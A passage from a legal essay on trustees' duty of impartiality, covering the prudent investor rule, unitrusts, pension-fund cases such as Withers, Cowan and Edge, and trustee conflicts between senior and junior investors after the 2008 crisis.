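American trustees had the same difficulty, and a change in the law of investment made it worse. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2017), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk*, trace the older law to the South Sea Bubble, a share-price crash in 1720. English judges then settled on a short list of safe investments, and many American states copied the lists. Massachusetts rejected them in 1830 and told trustees to invest as prudent men did, but judges gradually turned that standard back into rules against classes of "speculative" investment. They also assessed each holding separately, with hindsight. In 1931 a New Jersey court blamed executors for keeping shares that their testator had left in August 1929, because it was supposedly common knowledge that a crash was coming.

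The modern replacement is the prudent investor rule, which the American Law Institute endorsed in 1992 and which every state had adopted in some form by 2006. A trustee must choose a level of risk that suits the trust, judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, and normally diversify. She should consider total return, not just income.

This was hard to combine with a trust that paid income to one person and capital to another. Suppose the best portfolio for the £1 million returns 7 per cent a year, 2 per cent in dividends and 5 per cent in growth. The husband would get the dividends, £20,000 a year. To give him a reasonable income, the trustee would have to replace some of the shares with bonds, and the family as a whole would expect to end up with less.

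Section 104 of the Uniform Principal and Income Act 1997, another model statute for American states, lets the trustee choose the portfolio first and then divide the return by moving money between capital and income. In the example, she could transfer £20,000 of the growth to income, so that the husband received £40,000. The capital would still grow by £30,000, just enough to match 3 per cent inflation. If she had bought the 5 per cent bonds, she would have had to move £30,000 from income to capital to give the capital the same protection, leaving the husband with only £20,000. So if the shares perform as expected, the husband's income doubles at no cost to the children.

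The power has three conditions, which the Utah Code's *Trustee's power to adjust* (2010) reproduced. The trustee must be investing as a prudent investor. The terms of the trust must define what a beneficiary receives by reference to the trust's income. The trustee must also have applied the ordinary rules on income and capital and concluded that they do not let her treat the beneficiaries impartially. According to the official note, which the Maine Legislature reprinted, the trustee need not adjust anything if prudent investment and the traditional rules already carry out what the settlor wanted.

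Some limits guard against abuse. For instance, a trustee who is also a beneficiary may not make an adjustment, because she could pay herself. A settlor can exclude the power, but a clause that restricts adjustments between income and capital does so only if the terms clearly show that intention.

### Unitrusts

A unitrust replaces the yearly decision with a percentage. The husband receives, say, 4 per cent of the whole fund's value each year, whether the return came from dividends, interest or growth. If the fund earns 7 per cent in total and pays out 4 per cent of its opening value at the end of each year, the capital grows by 3 per cent and keeps pace with 3 per cent inflation.

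| £1 million over 20 years, with 3% inflation | Bonds paying 5% | 4% unitrust earning 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's first payment | £50,000 | £40,000 |
| Husband's twentieth payment | £50,000 | about £70,100 |
| Total paid to the husband | £1,000,000 | about £1,075,000 |
| Capital left for the children | £1,000,000 | about £1,806,000 |
| Capital in first-year prices | about £554,000 | £1,000,000 |

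The children do far better under the unitrust. The husband does slightly better if he lives for twenty years, but his annual payment does not pass £50,000 until the ninth year, and his total does not overtake the bondholder's until the sixteenth. An elderly husband might reasonably prefer the bonds.

Most of the improvement comes from the assumed 7 per cent return, which shares may not deliver. If the fund earned only 5 per cent, a 4 per cent unitrust would leave the children about 68 per cent of the original purchasing power. If it earned 7 per cent but costs took 1 per cent a year, they would have about 82 per cent. The payments also rise and fall with the market, although trustees can smooth them by averaging the fund's value over several years.

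Unlike the *Howe* formulas, a unitrust gives both sides a reason to want the fund to do well, since growth raises both the surviving spouse's payments and the children's inheritance. They may still disagree about risk, because a market crash could cut a poor spouse's income by a third, while the children can wait for the recovery.

Tax law helped both methods spread in America. Federal regulations that took effect in 2004 recognised the power to adjust and the unitrust, and most states that legislated did so that year or soon after. In England, the Law Commission had dropped a similar plan because it might be taxed unfavourably.

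### The 2018 Act and the law in the states

In 2018 the same commissioners issued the Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act to replace the 1997 version. The new Act sets an easier condition for adjusting. A trustee may adjust if she decides that it will help her to be impartial, whereas the 1997 Act allowed it only if the ordinary rules left her unable to be impartial. The 2018 Act also has a full set of rules for converting an ordinary income trust into a unitrust. The trustee can do this without going to court, but she must first notify the beneficiaries, who may object.

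The states do not all use the same version. By 2017, according to Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, all but one state had a power to adjust or a unitrust law, and many had both. Several states have since adopted the 2018 Act. Kansas's *Senate Bill No. 107* repealed the state's 1997 Act and adopted the new one. Arkansas adopted it in 2021, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams' *Out with the Old, in with the Updated* (2021). Gaymon's *Florida Adopts More Flexible Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act for Trusts* describes Florida's version. California's code now contains it too, according to Micheli's *Uniform Fiduciary Act* (2026).

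Other jurisdictions are still considering the Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act. On 27 April 2026, an Alaska Senate committee heard a bill to adopt it and held the bill over, according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *An Act adopting the Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act* (2026). A similar bill for the District of Columbia went to committee in December 2025, according to Open States' *Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act of 2025* (2025). Michigan adopted its law in 2004 with a power to adjust. A bill to let trustees there convert to a unitrust was still pending in April 2025, according to Greenleaf Trust's *Fiduciary's Power to Adjust* (2025).

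### What trustees did with their freedom

There is better evidence about how the prudent investor rule changed portfolios than about who gained from it. *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2007) examines bank-managed trusts between 1986 and 1997. States adopted the rule at different times, which made it possible to estimate the effect of each state's change in the law. After a state adopted it, banks and other institutional trustees held about 2 to 4 percentage points more of their trust assets in shares, mostly in place of government bonds and other investments the old law had regarded as safe. The overall proportion in shares rose by roughly 15 points during the 1990s, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff attribute at most a third of that rise to the state laws.

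After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that the rule had encouraged trustees to take too much risk, and some wanted to bring back lists of approved investments. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff tested part of this criticism in a 2017 study, using federal data on each bank's trust holdings and tax data on trustees' fees. The federal data recorded the kinds of asset until 2008 and total assets until 2012. If trustees were matching risk to their beneficiaries' circumstances, small trusts should have changed their investments least, because a $100,000 trust that supports a widow cannot bear the losses that a $1 million trust can.

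The results fitted that prediction. Banks whose average trust account was in the smallest quarter did not increase their shareholdings after the reform. The increase came mainly from banks between the 25th and 90th percentiles. The study also found signs that, after prices rose, trustees sold some shares to return to their planned mix. Annual changes in trust assets became less closely tied to the market in good years but stayed closely tied to it in bad ones. The study suggests that trustees rebalanced less in falling markets because they needed cash to pay beneficiaries.

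This is fairly good but indirect evidence that trustees did not simply rush into shares. The data describe whole banks, not individual trusts, so a bank with a modest average account may still have taken reckless risks with some of its trusts. The paper does not claim that the new portfolios were the best possible. The data also do not record how much each life tenant and remainderman received. A move from bonds to shares would have favoured remaindermen unless trustees used their power to adjust or converted to a unitrust. Many states introduced those reforms at about the same time, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

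### Discretion against rules

The best argument for giving trustees more discretion is that the fixed rules made families poorer. A trustee who has to buy bonds to produce enough income will sometimes give up a portfolio that would have left both sets of beneficiaries better off. A power to adjust lets her choose that portfolio and respond to inflation or a widow's illness, neither of which the *Chesterfield* formula could account for.

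A power to adjust weakens the check on favouritism, because the children can no longer just verify the trustee's sums and have to show that her judgment was unreasonable. Legislatures have made this harder by presuming that trustees act properly. Under the Minnesota Statutes' *Duty of Trustee as to Receipts and Expenditure* (2023), a trustee using the power must be impartial, but a determination that complies with the statute is presumed fair to all the beneficiaries. Micheli notes that California's version of the 2018 Act expressly applies the same presumption to a trustee's exercise of discretion.

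A trustee who takes no benefit for herself may still have reasons to favour some beneficiaries over others. Banks usually charge a small percentage of the fund, so they earn slightly more if they keep money in capital. At 1 per cent, a transfer of £20,000 changes the fee by only £200 a year, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff suggest that fear of a lawsuit may matter more to a bank than extra fees. That fear may not produce a fair result, because the beneficiary most likely to sue may just be the richest or the most bad-tempered, and unborn grandchildren cannot threaten to sue.

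Scane wanted courts to supervise investment results more closely, so that wide powers would not leave an injured beneficiary without a remedy. *Nestle* shows how difficult this would be, because judges would have to compare the trustee's actual portfolio with one the trustee never held. Unitrusts seem a better compromise where the fund can bear the changes in income, because they keep the trustee's freedom to invest and leave much less to decide each year.

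But somebody has to choose the percentage, and a trustee could favour either side through that choice. If the £1 million earns 7 per cent and prices rise by 3 per cent, a 3 per cent unitrust pays the husband £30,000 in the first year and leaves the children about £1.21 million in first-year prices after twenty years. A 5 per cent unitrust pays him £50,000 in the first year and leaves them about £823,000. Under the 2018 Act, the trustee has to tell the beneficiaries before she converts the trust, while they can still take the question to a court.

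## Pension funds and large classes of members, 1978 to 2025

In 1975 the retirement fund for New York City's teachers had 25,250 pensioners and 81,800 working members. Its trustees could not have asked them all what they wanted, the way the trustee of a family trust can. Members of a fund that size disagree about politics and morals. Some will draw their last payment next year, while others have not yet started work.

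Pension members also differ from the mother's family in what they are owed. Most of the disputes below concern defined-benefit schemes, which pay a pension set by a formula, whatever the investments earn. In a scheme that gives one-sixtieth of final salary for each year of service, a teacher who retires after thirty years with a salary of $60,000 gets $30,000 a year. If the fund does badly, someone, usually the employer, has to put in more money. Members therefore have little reason to argue about income and capital, and argue instead about whether the money will be there when they retire, who benefits from a surplus and who pays for a mistake. The employer also has a stake in these questions and often appoints some of the trustees.

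### Withers and New York City's bonds

In November 1975 New York City was weeks from default. Five municipal pension funds agreed to buy $2.53 billion of its bonds over about two and a half years, including $860 million from the teachers' fund. Retired teachers sued the trustees in federal district court in Manhattan (*Withers v. Teachers' Retirement System*, 1978). They said the trustees had bought speculative bonds to rescue the city, and that the money set aside for pensions already being paid belonged only to retired members.

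The bonds were a bad investment by ordinary standards. They had a very low credit rating and almost no market, and the purchases were expected to raise city-related securities from about 17 to 37 per cent of the fund. Judge Conner accepted that buying so many would have been imprudent if the city had been solvent. But the city provided 62 per cent of the fund's income, and the fund's assets covered only 40 per cent of what it owed. Its chief actuary calculated that without the city's contributions the reserves would run out in eight to ten years.

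The teachers' representatives among the trustees rejected the first version of the deal and had the fund's share cut from $1 billion to $860 million. The city was due to pay about that much into the fund over the same period, so they reasoned that the fund could end up no worse off than if the city went bankrupt and paid nothing. They also made the purchases conditional on a federal law to meet the city's seasonal borrowing needs, because without that law the city might have gone bankrupt anyway.

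Judge Conner rejected the claim that the retired teachers owned part of the fund. The fund moved money into separate accounts when members retired, but only on paper. Paying the retired members' pensions in full would have used up nearly 90 per cent of the assets. On the fund's figures for 1974, the remainder would have covered less than a tenth of the roughly $3 billion it owed to working members. The judge held that trustees who spent an underfunded scheme's assets on one class of members would breach their duty of impartiality.

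The retired teachers' interests differed, however. About 16,000 had a life expectancy of more than ten years and needed the city to keep paying. The existing reserves might have lasted the other 9,000 or so for the rest of their lives, so the bonds mostly exposed them to risk for other people's benefit. The court accepted this because the trustees owed their duty to the whole membership.

The New York trustees' purchase protected both pensions and jobs, so the outcome depended on their own account of their motives. The retired teachers relied on *Blankenship v. Boyle* (1971), in which the trustees of a mineworkers' fund had left large sums in interest-free accounts at a bank the union owned. Those trustees had also bought shares in electricity companies to help the union make the companies burn union-mined coal. More union coal meant more money for the fund, but the court found that the trustees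 had acted mainly for the union. The New York trustees testified that they had not considered teachers' jobs or the general welfare of the city, and Judge Conner believed them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court, affirmed his decision in January 1979.

### Cowan and the members' financial interest

An English judge considered a similar mixture of union policy and pension money in *Cowan and Others v. Scargill and Others* (1984, usually cited as 1985, the year of the law report). The mineworkers' pension scheme was worth over £3,000 million, according to PastPaperHero, a site for law students. The National Coal Board appointed five of the scheme's trustees and the National Union of Mineworkers appointed the other five. The union's trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund stopped increasing its overseas investments, withdrew from those it had, and kept out of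 energy industries that competed with coal. The Board's trustees went to court.

Sir Robert Megarry, the Vice-Chancellor, held that the union's trustees would breach their trust if they insisted. Trustees must act in the best interests of present and future beneficiaries, and when a trust exists to provide money, that normally means their best financial interests. Trustees may not turn down a more beneficial investment because of their own views, according to passages of the judgment reprinted in *Cowan v Scargill and Others*. The union's trustees argued that a prosperous coal industry was good for miners, but the beneficiaries included pensioners, widows and children who no longer depended on the industry, and Megarry thought any benefit to their pensions too remote. In *Withers*, by contrast, the trustees had evidence that their fund would run out of money without the city's support.

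If "best interests" means financial interests, members of a large fund who have different values still share an interest that the trustee can serve. Suppose half the members want to support British mining and the other half want coal left in the ground. No portfolio satisfies everyone, but a secure pension is useful to all of them, and each can spend it on whichever cause they like. The trustee doesn't have to poll the members or decide whose morals are better. Megarry allowed for a rare exception where all the beneficiaries are adults who share strict moral views and would rather have less money than profit from something they condemn, such as alcohol.

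English law has since become somewhat more flexible. Ernest Lim, a law professor in Singapore, sets out the current test in *Why Public Pension Funds Should Still Put Beneficiaries First* (2025). Trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think the members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. In a fund with 100,000 members, the trustees will struggle to show that the members share a particular concern.

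Treating members' interests as purely financial leaves some conflicts unresolved. A working miner has a financial interest in his job as well as his pension, and the two may point to different investments. In both *Cowan* and *Withers*, the courts counted only the interests people had as members of the pension scheme. This is defensible, since the miner shares that interest with a widow in the scheme, but it excludes his job, which may be his largest financial concern. Members who agree that only money matters can still disagree about how much risk to take and who should get a surplus.

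### Edge and the £29.9 million surplus

*Edge & Ors v Pension Ombudsman & Anor* (1999), a Court of Appeal case, arose from a surplus in the pension scheme for Britain's industrial training boards. In 1993 an actuary reported that the scheme had £29.9 million more than it needed and would lose some of its tax exemption unless it reduced the excess. The trustees used £10.9 million to lower employers' contributions, £6.6 million to credit working members with extra years of service and £2.9 million to lower those members' contributions. They kept £9.5 million in reserve. Existing pensioners got only their usual cost-of-living increases.

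Eric Nicholson had worked for one of the employers for more than 25 years and was to be made redundant on 31 December 1993. The extra service credit went only to people still employed on 1 April 1994, so he missed it by three months. He complained that a surplus built up largely by people like him was going to newcomers. The trustees replied that the scheme had lost over 700 contributing members since 1990 and needed employers who could afford to keep their staff. They added that pensions were index-linked and had tripled over fifteen years. An earlier cut-off date would also have given employers unplanned costs for the people they were making redundant.

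The Pensions Ombudsman, who decides complaints against pension schemes, upheld the complaint in 1997. He accepted that trustees may exclude a whole class of members, but not because of "undue partiality" towards another class. In his view, these trustees had mainly wanted to make the scheme attractive to the current workforce, and none of their reasons justified excluding the pensioners.

The trustees appealed to the High Court and won. Sir Richard Scott, by then the Vice-Chancellor, said that trustees with a discretion "are entitled to be partial". A judge could intervene if the trustees had considered something irrelevant or improper, or had reached a decision that no reasonable trustees could reach, but not because he thought their partiality excessive. The Court of Appeal agreed. It said the "so-called duty to act impartially" was no more than the ordinary duty of anyone who holds a discretionary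 power. Trustees must use the power for its proper purpose, consider what is relevant and ignore what is not. If they do, nobody can criticise them merely for preferring one group.

The court gave trustees a fairly demanding list of things to consider. They should ask where the surplus came from, and members whose past contributions plainly produced it would have a strong claim to better benefits. They should also consider whether employers can afford the scheme, whether workers still find it worth joining, and whether pensions have kept up with prices. The trustees decide how much weight each factor deserves. The judges noted that this approach closely resembles the test English courts apply to decisions by public authorities.

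Some of the trustees were working members and gained from their own decision. The Ombudsman relied on the strict rules about loyalty and wanted these trustees to hand back their extra benefits. Scott thought this "quite simply ridiculous", since the scheme's rules required some trustees to be current employees. The Court of Appeal agreed with him. A 1995 statute had already settled the point for later cases. This approach is practical, but it allows one group of members to have both votes on the board and a personal stake in the result, while members with competing interests may have neither.

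Trustees of British schemes still rely on *Edge* when deciding how to use a surplus. Fieldfisher's *Trustee refund of pension surplus held to be reasonable* describes a complaint by a Bristol Water pensioner whose trustees planned to return a surplus of about £12 million to the employers when the scheme closed, although they could have used it to increase pensions. The Ombudsman found their decision reasonable, even though other trustees might have decided differently. The law firm Stephenson Harwood likewise advises that trustees asked to release a surplus to an employer do not necessarily have to obtain something for members in return.

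### White and the cost of a mistake in Oregon

The board of Oregon's public employees' pension fund credited the accounts of members who joined before 1996 with 20 per cent for 1999. Public employers sued, and a trial judge held that the board had abused its discretion and neglected the reserves that the law required. The actuaries recalculated the figure as 11.33 per cent, which meant that a member who started the year with $100,000 had been credited with $8,670 too much. In 2004 the board dropped its appeal and settled.

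One retired and two working members then challenged the settlement in *White v. Public Employees Retirement Board* (Oregon Supreme Court, 2011). They said it had cut members' benefits by $1.6 billion for no visible gain, when an appeal would have cost very little. They argued that the board had to get as much as it could for the members.

The court disagreed. The fund had tens of thousands of members, some a few days from retirement and others decades away. Money credited to the older accounts could not go into the reserves that protected everyone. The court quoted the Restatement's rule on impartiality and held that the board could put the fund's long-term stability ahead of larger credits for one group. The settlement was reasonable because the board expected to lose the appeal and the legislature had already written most of the trial judge's rulings into law.

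The court also refused to give the board unlimited discretion. It rejected the board's argument that it had done its duty if members received the pensions the statute promised. A board that mismanaged the fund for decades, the court said, would still be in breach even if the legislature then paid every pension. The board also defended a transfer of $61 million from a reserve to the accounts of the employers who had sued, arguing that all the money stayed in the system. The court replied that moving money between accounts affects what employers pay and what members may later receive. One of the fund's own actuaries had conceded that the board's method could grossly overestimate the employers' losses. The court sent that part of the case back for trial to determine whether the amount was rationally related to any real loss.

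A footnote cites a related decision from the same year, *Arken v. City of Portland*. The fund had overpaid a group of retirees, and one option was to let them keep the money and treat the cost as an administrative expense. The court held that this would be a breach of duty, because working members would be paying for a windfall to retired ones.

### Whether impartiality adds anything

If *Edge* is right, removing the word "impartiality" from pension law would change nothing, and there is a good case for this view. Members of a defined-benefit scheme do not own shares in its surplus, so a judge has no obvious baseline for measuring favouritism. The *Edge* trustees could have divided their £6.6 million equally or by length of service, need or contributions. Each method is defensible, but they favour different members. A court that calls one of them unduly partial is probably just choosing another,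 when the scheme's rules gave that choice to the trustees.

In *The Short-form 'Best Interests Duty'* (2018), the barrister David Pollard calls the phrase "best interests of the beneficiaries" "mad, bad and dangerous to know". Taken literally, it would require a trustee to give the trust all her own money. It may also mislead trustees into thinking they can override the trust deed, and it encourages people to judge decisions by how they turned out. It gives very little guidance to a trustee who must choose between beneficiaries, since the best decision for the pensioners may be the worst for the workers.

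Pollard thinks trustees should use each power for its proper purpose and promote the success of the trust. A pension trustee should try to pay the correct benefits, not the largest possible ones. This fits *White* well. Pollard says that, within the limits of proper purpose, trustees must still act fairly between categories of beneficiary, and he thinks "fairly" probably means the same as "impartially".

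Three American pension lawyers, Zuiker, Gary and Johnson, argue in *Investor Fiduciary Duties in the Crosshairs* (2025) that courts and politicians neglect impartiality. They cite a 1996 Supreme Court opinion, *Varity v. Howe*, under which trustees must take impartial account of all beneficiaries' interests and preserve assets for future claims. In a fund with members aged 25 and 75, they argue, a board that concentrates on short-term returns may leave the younger members bearing the long-term risks without compensation. On this view, trustees must look for such conflicts even when nobody has complained.

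A defender of *Edge* can reply that the interests of 25-year-olds are plainly relevant, so trustees who ignore them fail the ordinary test anyway. This answers cases of neglect, and it would also explain the *Hodges* case in New Hampshire, where the trustees never considered the people they cut out. It is less convincing where trustees consider a group every time but never give it anything. Suppose a scheme has a surplus every five years, and its trustees always note that pensions are index-linked and then give the money to the workers. Each decision might survive review under *Edge*, even though a pensioner looking back over twenty years would see that the workers had received every surplus.

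Impartiality has also decided cases in which a trustee had no obvious improper purpose. In *Sturgis*, the executor had to sell the farm because it yielded the widow almost nothing, and he could not have avoided selling it by considering her position more carefully. In *Arken*, the Oregon court ruled out a particular way of sharing the cost of a mistake. That method would have made one group pay for another, which is why it could also be called a misuse of the board's power to pay expenses.

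These cases can be reconciled by what the beneficiaries were entitled to. Dr Sturgis's widow had a right to income, and Oregon's working members had accounts that the board could not use to pay for someone else's windfall. No pensioner in *Edge* had a right to any of the surplus. The Court of Appeal was probably correct to leave a gift of that kind to the trustees, but its description of impartiality is too broad for cases where a trustee's choice reduces something a beneficiary already has. Even in *Edge*, the court said that trustees must ask what is "fair and equitable in all the circumstances". A duty to weigh relevant matters does not by itself require trustees to ask that question, so the court's own test retains part of the duty of impartiality.

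### Who the beneficiary of a public fund is

Since 2025, the American debate has been about whether the trustees of public funds should owe their duties to members at all. State and local funds hold more than $6 trillion, and state laws generally require their managers to invest solely for the members. In *The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance* (2025; final version in the *Texas Law Review*, March 2026), Fisch and Schwartz argue that this requirement is a mistake.

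Their main reason is that members' benefits are fixed. Suppose a city fund puts $100 million into local housing that earns 4 per cent, when it could have earned 6 per cent elsewhere. The fund earns $2 million less each year, but a retired teacher's $30,000 pension stays the same. Taxpayers eventually have to make up the difference. If the fund does better than expected, the surplus goes to the government. An investor in a mutual fund, by contrast, gains or loses with every decision the manager makes.

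Fisch and Schwartz also argue that members run little risk of losing their pensions, because governments can raise taxes to pay them. Even in Detroit, the largest municipal bankruptcy in American history, pensioners received 95 per cent or more of what they had been promised. Members also do not choose the fund or its values, since they join it by taking a public job. Elected officials often run these funds or sit on their boards, and some state laws require local investments or forbid particular holdings. In 2021, for example, Maine ordered its fund to sell its fossil-fuel investments. Judges say that managers must serve only the members but usually find a way to uphold investments with a public purpose. Fisch and Schwartz take this as a sign that the rule is wrong.

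One proposal would make the fund itself the principal, much as some courts hold that directors owe their duties to the company. Managers would work out the fund's goals from legislation, its investment policy and the way its board is chosen. Depending on these goals, they could support housing or avoid tobacco without pretending that this would maximise returns, or they could concentrate on returns. Courts would still punish selfishness and bad faith but otherwise defer to the managers, and voters could remove the officials responsible.

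Fisch and Schwartz reject impartiality as a solution. Fischel and Langbein had earlier noticed that workers may want a fund to protect their jobs while pensioners want it to protect their cheques, and suggested that trustees be impartial between the two groups. Fisch and Schwartz object that impartiality gives trustees no way to weigh one group against the other, and that fiduciary duties work best with a single principal. They make the same objection to Rose's *Public Wealth Maximization* (2018), which shares their starting point about who bears the risk but would have trustees owe their duties directly to the public.

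Lim, replying in July 2025, draws on English law to argue that such a drastic change is unnecessary. A statute or trust deed can already direct trustees to pursue social aims, and their duty to members then adjusts accordingly. Where the documents don't mention such aims, trustees must balance risk against return, which is less rigid than maximising returns. They may consider an investment's effect on the portfolio and even on the whole economy, so they might be able to invest in affordable housing because a stronger economy helps the fund. Lim also notes that a pension fund, unlike a company, has no legal personality, so it is odd to treat it as the principal. He worries that managers who owed no duty to members would be harder to hold to account and easier for politicians to use. Fisch and Schwartz themselves mention a Louisiana treasurer who stopped investing with BlackRock to protect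 the fossil-fuel industry.

Lim is most persuasive about funds with clear instructions, because English law can uphold the same investments for them without removing the members' protection. He is less persuasive about funds without such instructions. If trustees may justify an investment by its effect on the whole economy, they can justify almost anything, and Lim concedes that the reasoning "may seem tenuous". Fisch and Schwartz could fairly answer that such reasoning is the sort of pretence they want to end.

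Other critics dispute that political control is healthy. A note in the *Texas Law Review*, *The Personnel Is Political*, argues that political influence over the choice of trustees contributes to the funds' financial troubles. The Reason Foundation's *Depoliticizing public employee pension plans* says that retirement boards are not legislatures, and that taxpayers, employers and members all pay if returns suffer. Zuiker and his colleagues argue that the money is not the government's to direct, because the fund holds it in trust for the participants. The argument also involves state attorneys general, who advise public funds. In June 2026 a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *State Attorneys General Must Correct Investor Fiduciary Duty Guidance*, complained that attorneys general on both sides had overlooked established duties and left trustees with inconsistent advice.

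The older cases raise a difficulty for Fisch and Schwartz, because they show that the taxpayer's guarantee is weakest when members most need it. The city that had guaranteed New York teachers' pensions was about to run out of money, and the teachers' fund could cover only 40 per cent of its debts. Fisch and Schwartz reply that public insolvency is extremely rare, but they accept that poor returns can also lead to higher employee contributions or smaller cost-of-living increases. Members with fixed pensions can therefore still lose money when the fund does badly.

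Naming the fund as principal also does not remove the conflict. Its managers would still have to balance taxpayers, workers and pensioners, and the fund has no preferences of its own to break a tie. Legislation may settle the matter, as it did in Maine. Where it does not, Fisch and Schwartz rely on elections to discipline the managers. But pensioners are a small minority of voters, and a majority that wants lower taxes or a new bridge may be content for the pension fund to take the risk.

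## Shareholders, creditors and investor classes, 2008 to 2022

In *Cowan*, Megarry treated money as an interest that all the members of a pension fund share. The 2008 financial crisis showed that investors who want only money can still want opposite things from the same trustee. Banks had put mortgages and other loans into pools and sold claims on each pool in ranked classes called tranches. Senior investors had first claim on whatever the pool produced and accepted a lower return. Junior, or subordinated, investors earned more but got nothing until the seniors had received everything they were due. While borrowers kept paying, the trustee had little to decide. After a default, the trustee had to choose between selling the assets and waiting, and the classes often disagreed about which was better.

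### Orion and the mortgage servicers

Orion Finance Corporation was a structured investment vehicle, a company that borrowed for short periods to buy longer-term securities that paid more. In 2007 the value of such securities fell sharply. *UK Court Deals with US SIV Dispute* (O'Driscoll, 2008) reports that the credit rating agency Moody's downgraded Orion's notes on 30 November and that the trustee, the Bank of New York, took control of the assets four days later. On 14 January 2008 Orion failed to pay its senior investors, which made all the senior debt due at once.

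One of those investors was the Montana Board of Investments, which had put $50 million of state and local government money into Orion. Its director explained the dispute in a letter to two state senators, South (2008), *Axon and Orion Securities*. The letter lists about $720 million of senior debt and $65 million of junior debt, although Schwarcz writes of billions of dollars at stake. The senior creditors wanted an immediate sale at which they could bid with their notes instead of cash. The junior creditors would then have had to pay the seniors in full or lose their claim on the assets. A sale at the prices of the time would barely have covered the senior debt, so the juniors wanted to wait for the market to recover.

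The trustee feared a lawsuit whichever side it obeyed, so in May 2008 it applied to the English High Court. In *Bank of New York v Montana Board of Investments*, Mr Justice Floyd, applying New York law, held that the seniors had no contractual right to dictate the sale. The trustee held the assets for both classes and had to use its own discretion, though he did not say how. Four months after the judgment, the seniors were still negotiating with the trustee over a restructuring.

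Servicers, the firms that collect mortgage payments for investors, faced a similar conflict when a pool paid interest to one class and principal to another. Cutting a struggling homeowner's interest rate took money from the first class, and reducing the principal took it from the second. Schwarcz says that servicers avoided the choice by foreclosing, even where a new repayment plan might have recovered more. He cites a study of almost 32,000 sales in June 2009, in which the average loss was 64.7 per cent of the original loan.

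He also cites research suggesting that some foreclosures made economic sense, so conflict among investors probably does not explain them all. Congress still changed the law in 2009, requiring servicers who restructured loans on owner-occupied homes to maximise value for the investors as a whole rather than for a particular class. Investors could apparently still agree otherwise.

### Three possible rules

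Schwarcz had been an expert witness for the institutions that held Orion's junior debt. In his 2010 article, he asked what a trustee in this position should do when the contract leaves the choice open.

Schwarcz thinks a duty of impartiality gives too little guidance, because a pool of investors, unlike a family trust, has no settlor whose wishes the trustee can consult. He adds that a family trustee can usually satisfy everyone by preserving the property, whereas a trustee for investors must try to maximise its value after a default. That involves risk, and the trustee can expect a lawsuit if the gamble fails. He slightly overstates the contrast, since inflation made it hard for the trustee in *Nestle* to satisfy everyone by preserving the capital. But he is right that an instruction to be impartial does not help a trustee decide whether to sell now or next year.

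Schwarcz argues that subordination usually obliges juniors to hand over money they receive until the seniors have been repaid, but does not necessarily let the seniors decide when to sell. On this view, the trustee may not be justified in favouring the seniors just because the contract ranks them first.

Schwarcz argues that the trustee should favour the juniors, even though they agreed to be paid last, once the collateral (the property that secures the debt) safely covers what the seniors are due. A creditor can never collect more than the debt plus interest, so the trustee can then do nothing more for the seniors, and any further gain must go to the juniors. If waiting is likely to raise the collateral's price, the trustee should wait, and the seniors will receive interest for the delay. Schwarcz calls this arguably Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other choice would make one person better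 off without making another worse off. He concedes that a senior investor who is short of cash might default on its own debts while it waits.

This reasoning does not apply to the mother's trust. A trustee for investors can calculate exactly what the senior investors are due, but the trustee of a family trust does not know how long the husband will live, so she can rarely tell when he is safely provided for.

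### When the collateral barely covers the senior debt

Suppose a failed company owes $80 million to senior investors and $40 million to junior investors, with 5 per cent interest on both debts. The trustee can sell the collateral today or in a year, when its value will have risen by 25 per cent or fallen by 10 per cent. The table gives the average amount each class can expect.

| Collateral today and the trustee's choice | Seniors ($m) | Juniors ($m) | Total ($m) |
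|---|---|---|---|
| $100m, sell now | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| $100m, wait, with a rise and a fall equally likely | 84 | 23.5 | 107.5 |
| $100m, wait, with a fall three times as likely | 84 | 14.75 | 98.75 |
| $84m, sell now | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| $84m, wait, with a rise and a fall equally likely | 79.8 | 10.5 | 90.3 |
| $84m, wait, with a fall three times as likely | 77.7 | 5.25 | 82.95 |

Schwarcz's rule works well if the collateral is worth $100 million today. Even after a fall it would be worth $90 million, which covers the seniors' $80 million and a year's interest, so the trustee can concentrate on the juniors. She should wait if a rise and a fall are equally likely, and sell if a fall is three times as likely as a rise.

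Collateral worth $84 million also covers the senior debt today, but a 10 per cent fall over the next year would leave the seniors $8.4 million short of what they would then be due. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, waiting a year raises the expected total by $6.3 million. All of that gain goes to the juniors, while the seniors can expect slightly less than they could have today. If a fall is three times as likely as a rise, waiting reduces the expected total. The juniors would still prefer to wait, because they could gain $17 million and lose only $4 million.

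Schwarcz recognises the danger and suggests that the trustee be ready to sell as soon as the collateral falls to a minimum value. That works if prices fall gradually and buyers are available. In July 2008, when the restructuring of the vehicle once called Cheyne Finance began, the first of its assets to be auctioned fetched only 44 per cent of their face value, well below analysts' predictions, according to *Cheyne assets disappoint in rescue auction*. In such a market, a trustee who waits for the collateral to fall to the minimum may act too late.

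If the collateral may not cover even the senior debt, Schwarcz would have the trustee compare each class's likely gains and losses. She should favour the seniors unless the collateral's value is likely to rise enough to repay a material part of the junior debt. In that case she should wait, because both classes would benefit from the rise. This part of his rule is less convincing, because the seniors bear nearly all the loss if the forecast is wrong, and the juniors have an incentive to produce an optimistic one.

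### Instructions, separate trustees and courts

Investors can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance who will instruct the trustee. In *Citibank NA v MBIA Assurance SA & Ors*, an English case from 2006, a company had issued several classes of notes, and the insurer MBIA had guaranteed some of them. The contract allowed MBIA to instruct the trustee without considering the other noteholders' interests. A hedge fund holding some of the most junior notes took part in the case. The court upheld MBIA's instructions because the noteholders had bought on those terms, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

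Schwarcz supports this approach for sophisticated investors, but with two limits. A trustee should not have to follow an instruction that has no reasonable connection with the benefit the contract was meant to provide, or one that would cause or worsen a serious market failure.

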